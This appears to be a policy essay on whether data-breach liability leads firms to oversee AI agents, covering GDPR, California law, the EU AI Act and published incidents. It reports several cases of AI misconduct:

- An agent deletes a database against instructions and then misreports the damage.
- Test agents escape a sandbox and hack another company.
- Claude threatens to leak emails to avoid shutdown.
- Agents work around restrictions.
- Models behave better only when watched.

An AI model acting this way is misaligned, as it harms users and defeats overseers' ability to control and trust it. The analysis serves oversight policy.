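Suppose a Dublin accountancy firm is auditing a manufacturer with 400 employees and holds the payroll as a controller. Thirty of the employees live in California, and the payroll includes their Social Security numbers. The audit contract requires the firm to report any disclosure within 24 hours of discovering it.

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Usual mistake |
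|---|---|---|
| Monday 2 March, 16:10 | The agent emails the manufacturer's folder to another client. Nobody at the firm notices. | Relying on complaints to find errors |
| Tuesday 3 March, 09:30 | The recipient, who has opened the payroll, phones. By 10:00 a partner has confirmed the mistake, and the 72 hours are running. | Starting the count when the investigation ends |
| Tuesday, 10:10 | Staff suspend the agent, halt log deletion and export its records and permissions. | Deleting the agent, or changing its settings first |
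| Tuesday, 10:40 | The partner tells the recipient that the folder contains trade secrets and personal data and arrived by mistake, and asks for written confirmation of deletion. | Sending a vague apology, or attaching the folder again |
| Tuesday, 15:00 | The partner tells the manufacturer. The contract's deadline is 10:00 on Wednesday. | Waiting to find out who was at fault |
| Wednesday 4 March | The firm notifies its insurer and asks the AI provider what it has kept. | Asking for deletion before saving a copy |
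| Thursday 5 March | The firm sends the Irish regulator an initial report. It judges the risk to be high and starts telling the employees. | Holding the report until every fact is known |
| Friday 6 March, 10:00 | The GDPR's 72 hours end. | Assuming that a call to the client was enough |
| Thursday 2 April | California's 30 days end for the manufacturer, which owns the payroll and learned of the disclosure on 3 March. | Applying only Irish law to all 400 employees |

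If the firm had instead run the payroll as the manufacturer's processor, it would have had to tell the manufacturer without undue delay, and the manufacturer would have had to report to its own regulator. Under the European guidelines, the manufacturer's 72 hours would have started when the partner called at 15:00 on Tuesday and ended at 15:00 on Friday.

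## Judging whether disclosure liability supports wider oversight of agents

The Dublin firm could suspend its agent and trace the misdirected folder the same morning because the agent had its own account, limited permissions and a log. A firm may pay for these controls only to avoid liability for leaks, but its staff can also use them to notice and stop an agent that deletes files, invents figures or ignores instructions. On this optimistic argument, disclosure liability leads firms to fund some of the wider oversight that AI agents need, without any new law.

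The argument depends on oversight being expensive to set up and cheap to extend. Suppose an approval and logging system costs $150,000 a year and reduces a firm's expected liability for disclosures by $180,000. The firm also expects to lose $20,000 a year from files that its agent deletes by mistake. It wouldn't buy the system just to prevent those deletions, but once it has the system, adding a rule that pauses the agent before any large deletion might cost only $5,000. But if many victims can't prove their losses and the expected saving falls to $60,000, the firm won't buy the system, and the mistaken deletions will also go uncaught.

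### What leak prevention would catch

| Failure | Example | What measures against leaks would do |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking information | The accountants' agent attaches one client's payroll to another client's email | A limit on recipients or an approval step stops the email |
| Deleting data | In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database | Read-only access prevents it, but a filter on outgoing messages doesn't, because nothing leaves |
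| Deceiving users | The AI model Claude, running an office vending machine in a test, offered to deliver products in person | Almost nothing, because the message contains no secret |
| Exceeding instructions | OpenAI's test agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face | Network limits help, unless the agent finds a flaw in them, as these agents did |
| Harming people who have no claim | An attacker hijacks an advice agent, which nudges users towards bad choices over many conversations | Very little, because each message looks harmless |

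In the Replit case, the agent deleted a database after the customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the database. An ordinary permission setting would have prevented the deletion, but a filter for confidential facts would not have caught the false statement.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a hijacked adviser and a vending machine run by an AI agent. When the Wall Street Journal tried the vending system in its offices, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A vending business has hardly any secrets, so disclosure liability gives its owner almost no reason to supervise the agent.

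Leak prevention sometimes helps with conduct that has little to do with leaks. In another test, Anthropic gave Claude access to the emails of an invented company. Claude read that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information from the same emails unless they cancelled the plan. If the company had kept that information out of Claude's reach, Claude would have had nothing to threaten anyone with. A filter on outgoing messages would have been less reliable, since it might not block a message that gave a person facts about themselves.

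The overlap is therefore largest for measures that restrict what an agent can do and smallest for measures that inspect what it sends. A log could in principle record all five failures, but someone has to read it knowing what to look for.

### Records of the agent are also records of people

The log that makes oversight possible is full of personal data about staff and clients, which the GDPR requires a firm to keep to a minimum. Human rights law also protects employees' privacy. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company read an engineer's private messages on a work Yahoo Messenger account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights held that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life, partly because they never established whether the company had warned him that it might read the messages.

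Trimming a log tends to remove the details that are least useful for investigating leaks and most useful for investigating other conduct. Suppose the accountants record only the time, file, tool and recipient of each action. They could trace a misdirected payroll or a mass deletion, but they couldn't tell from the log that the agent had given a client the wrong filing deadline, because that error was in the text of the message.

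Firms can manage this conflict. The GDPR sets no fixed time limit for logs but requires a purpose for keeping them. Checking whether an agent misleads clients is a reasonable purpose if the firm adopts it before collecting the data. The accountants could keep the short record of every action for a year and the full text of one conversation in 50 for a month, after telling staff that reviewers may read the text. A sample of that size would probably reveal an agent that often misleads clients, but could easily miss one that rarely does.

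### Records as evidence against the firm

A firm may also prefer not to examine its agent's behaviour, since the agent's written reasoning and the firm's own test reports can become evidence against it. Ignorance can help a defendant under a statute that requires knowledge, but it usually does not help if the court asks what the firm should have known, or if the firm must prove its security was adequate. Disclosure law therefore discourages deliberate ignorance fairly well.

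However, the GDPR's burden of proof concerns the handling of personal data. A customer who says that an agent lied about a product will usually have to prove it. A defence lawyer might therefore prefer a log that lists every file and recipient but omits the agent's reasoning and most of its conversations.

Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a claimant can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, so a firm can tighten its agent's permissions after a disclosure without admitting fault. The rule does not protect the firm's earlier test results. Aviation law goes further by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits. A similar rule for investigations of AI agents would give firms less reason to avoid finding out what went wrong, but it would also make claims harder to prove unless victims could still obtain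 the underlying records.

### Secrecy and *X.AI v. Bonta*

Trade secret law rewards companies for telling outsiders as little as possible. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) argues that companies' property rights in their algorithms obstruct outside scrutiny, even when the algorithms may discriminate against people. A deployer could similarly claim that its agent's test results or incident reports are trade secrets. It may also have promised clients not to discuss their files, which would limit what it could publish about a leak.

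*X.AI v. Bonta* shows how a court responds when a company uses secrecy to resist a disclosure law. Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and whether the data include personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and was too vague.

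On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. PPC Land (2026) explains that the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had argued in hypotheticals. In its complaint, xAI acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets, but did not allege that its own were unique or distinctively cleaned. In the California chapter of *Trade Secrets 2026*, Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic quote the judge's criticism of this "generalized, abstract pleading". xAI's argument that the law was vague also failed at this stage, partly because xAI had used "dataset", the word it called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

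xAI came closest on free speech. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win on that ground, which was not enough for an injunction. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The law remains in force.

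The appeal could also affect laws on agents. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. This could put nearly any disclosure law at risk, including California's law on frontier AI, the most advanced models. The warning comes largely from a lawyer at LASST, which filed a brief against xAI, though the lawyer expects California to win. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief supporting California, which argues for a less demanding test when a law requires accurate information about a commercial product.

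A law requiring incident reports could avoid some of these objections. Judge Bernal distinguished between making a company address the public and making it report to the government, and the precedent he applied restricts the first most strictly. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the property claim depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. Monsanto's rights over its pesticide data varied by date for the same reason. A company that creates an agent's log after a reporting law takes effect would therefore find it hard to argue that the state had taken its secret.

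Outsiders usually need to know only what the agent did, how often it did it and what the firm changed, and the firm can disclose these facts without revealing its trade secrets. If a firm hides this information too, an employee can sometimes report it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But an incident in which an agent nearly wiped a hospital's records may not involve a violation of law, so an employee who reported it might not be protected.

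### Watching data and ignoring conduct

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes access control, which governs the data an agent may use, from action control, which governs what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do with them. Disclosure liability gives a firm a strong reason to pay for access control and the part of action control that covers sending data. The accountants could block every outgoing tax number and still let the agent file returns or pay invoices without oversight.

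Once a firm has bought software that checks every use of a tool, a rule about payments costs little more than a rule about attachments. But there is often a cheaper way to prevent leaks than buying such software. In the example above, suppose that for $30,000 the firm could give the agent a copy of its files with the names and figures replaced by codes, and that this alone would reduce expected liability by $150,000. The approval and logging system could then save at most another $30,000 in disclosure liability, plus the $20,000 in deletions, so it would no longer be worth paying $150,000 for. The firm would be right to choose the coded copy, which is good for the people in the files, but this would leave nobody overseeing what the agent does.

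### Direct duties in the AI Act

Disclosure liability arises only when someone's protected information is disclosed. A legislator can instead require oversight directly, whether or not anyone has suffered a loss, as Article 26 of the European Union's AI Act does for deployers of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities about risks and incidents. If they use the system at work, they must also inform the affected workers. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for a large company the higher limit applies.

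These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports that on 29 June the member states gave final approval to a postponement. According to the European Commission, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in certain areas, such as employment, education and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products such as lifts or toys.

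Many agents may never fall under Article 26. The accountants' email agent, for example, is not obviously used in a high-risk area. General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines from May 2026 under which such a system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other documents suggest such uses are feasible.

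Providers therefore have a reason to exclude high-risk uses thoroughly. If the accountants then adapted the agent to screen job applicants, the law could treat them as the provider of a high-risk system and impose much heavier duties on them. The original provider would not have to help them comply if it had clearly ruled out such adaptation.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act puts the duty in the wrong place, because providers must design systems that people can oversee, but deployers, who are closest to what the agent does, have no clear duty to put the provider's oversight measures into practice. This reading is debatable, since Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions. It also leaves them free to organise how they implement the provider's oversight measures, which suggests that the drafters expected deployers to implement them.

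Their practical objection is harder to answer. The Act assumes that a person can understand what the system is doing in time to halt it in a safe state. But an agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone reads the first, and stopping it after it has emailed payroll data does not undo the disclosure. Close supervision also removes much of the reason for using an agent. Some research suggests that models behave better when given cues that they are being monitored, so an agent's good record during a supervised trial may not predict its later behaviour.

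In the text that activeMind.legal reproduces, the duty to keep logs covers only automatically generated logs under the deployer's control, and does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. The accountants would have to keep their agent's log, but not the records of an outside search engine that the agent used. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It says a deployer needs a named reviewer with authority to decide, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

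Article 26 covers more kinds of harm than disclosure liability, but it applies to far fewer agents. An agent that unfairly rejects job applicants can come under Article 26 even if it leaks nothing. The GDPR's security duty applies to almost every agent that handles personal data. Until December 2027 at the earliest, a European firm deciding whether to log what its agent does will have to rely mainly on the GDPR, its contracts and its own judgement.

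### The gap in California's frontier law

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, already requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident.

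The reason is the law's definition of an incident. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The theft of credentials and private code is far below both thresholds.

The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED treats OpenAI's test as excluded. That reading is open to dispute, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill and had not asked the models to leave the test environment. Even if the exclusion did not apply, a prosecutor would still have had to show deception and the greater catastrophic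 risk.

Data breach law generally requires a Californian company that leaks one customer's unencrypted Social Security number to tell that customer, but a developer whose agents break into another company may have no duty to tell anyone if no listed personal data are involved. Any report under Senate Bill 53 would go to the state rather than to the public or the victim. Senate Bill 53 also applies only to developers, so an ordinary deployer whose agent did the same thing would have nothing to report under it.

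The gap makes it hard to know how common such incidents are. In July 2026 KQED found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier model developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment. Other developers may have had no escapes, or may not have disclosed them. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considered it strong but that the work was not finished.

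### What organisations have changed

Surveys suggest that many companies cannot track what their agents do, though the surveys' sponsors often sell monitoring tools. In 2025 Dimensional Research surveyed 353 IT professionals for SailPoint, which sells software for controlling access. Only 52% said that their companies could track and audit the data their agents used or shared, and 80% reported that agents had taken unintended actions. Many companies had also only recently started using agents, which may have affected the results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, an academic team with no product to sell, examined public information about 30 agents. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, though the developers may have run tests without publishing the results.

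Published incidents give a better idea of why organisations change their practices:

| Organisation | What it changed | What came before | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, 2023 | Banned ChatGPT | Engineers had uploaded source code | Protecting its own secrets |
| Replit, 2025 | Promised to separate test databases from live ones | Lemkin described the deletion online | Reputation |
| Bee Cheng Hiang, 2026 | Promised to improve its data protection | Singapore's regulator investigated | Regulator |
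| Unnamed companies, 2026 | Promised not to train AI on data taken from private messages | Ireland's regulator objected | Regulator |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Deactivated one model and called for stronger monitoring of internal tests | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Reputation at first, with regulators following |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations | Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites | Unclear |

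Replit is the clearest case of a company acting to protect its reputation. Lemkin had not sued, but within days of his posts the chief executive announced the separate databases and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. The changes also dealt with data deletion, which disclosure liability does little to prevent.

KQED reports that OpenAI said in a July statement that the Hugging Face break-in showed a need for better alignment, stronger cyber protections during evaluations and closer monitoring of internal tests. The state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August and the first lawsuit followed in September, so neither can have caused the statement, although the company's lawyers surely expected both. The statement is also weaker evidence of wider oversight than a change that an outsider has checked.

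Anthropic's decision to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations is harder to explain. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reported that Claude had acted on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended access anyway, ten days after LASST sued OpenAI, nine days after a report that the FTC was investigating both companies, and shortly before selling shares to the public. Fear of lawsuits, regulators or nervous investors could explain the decision, and so could a wish to stop the behaviour.

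Like the coded copy of the accountants' files, the suspension sensibly removes the opportunity for harm but does not by itself help anyone see or correct what an agent does once it has internet access again. It applied to Anthropic's own evaluations, so it did not directly change how customers supervise their agents.

Some evidence points the other way. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain danger thresholds, according to KQED. Such promises are mostly voluntary, and a company that drops one is not liable under disclosure law.

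None of the changes in the table followed an award of damages. Six publicised cases can't show that liability has no effect, since companies rarely announce that their lawyers insisted on a change. Liability may work mainly through client contracts and the questions insurers ask before renewing a policy. There is little public evidence about how often clients or insurers require a firm to monitor anything its agent does besides handling data.
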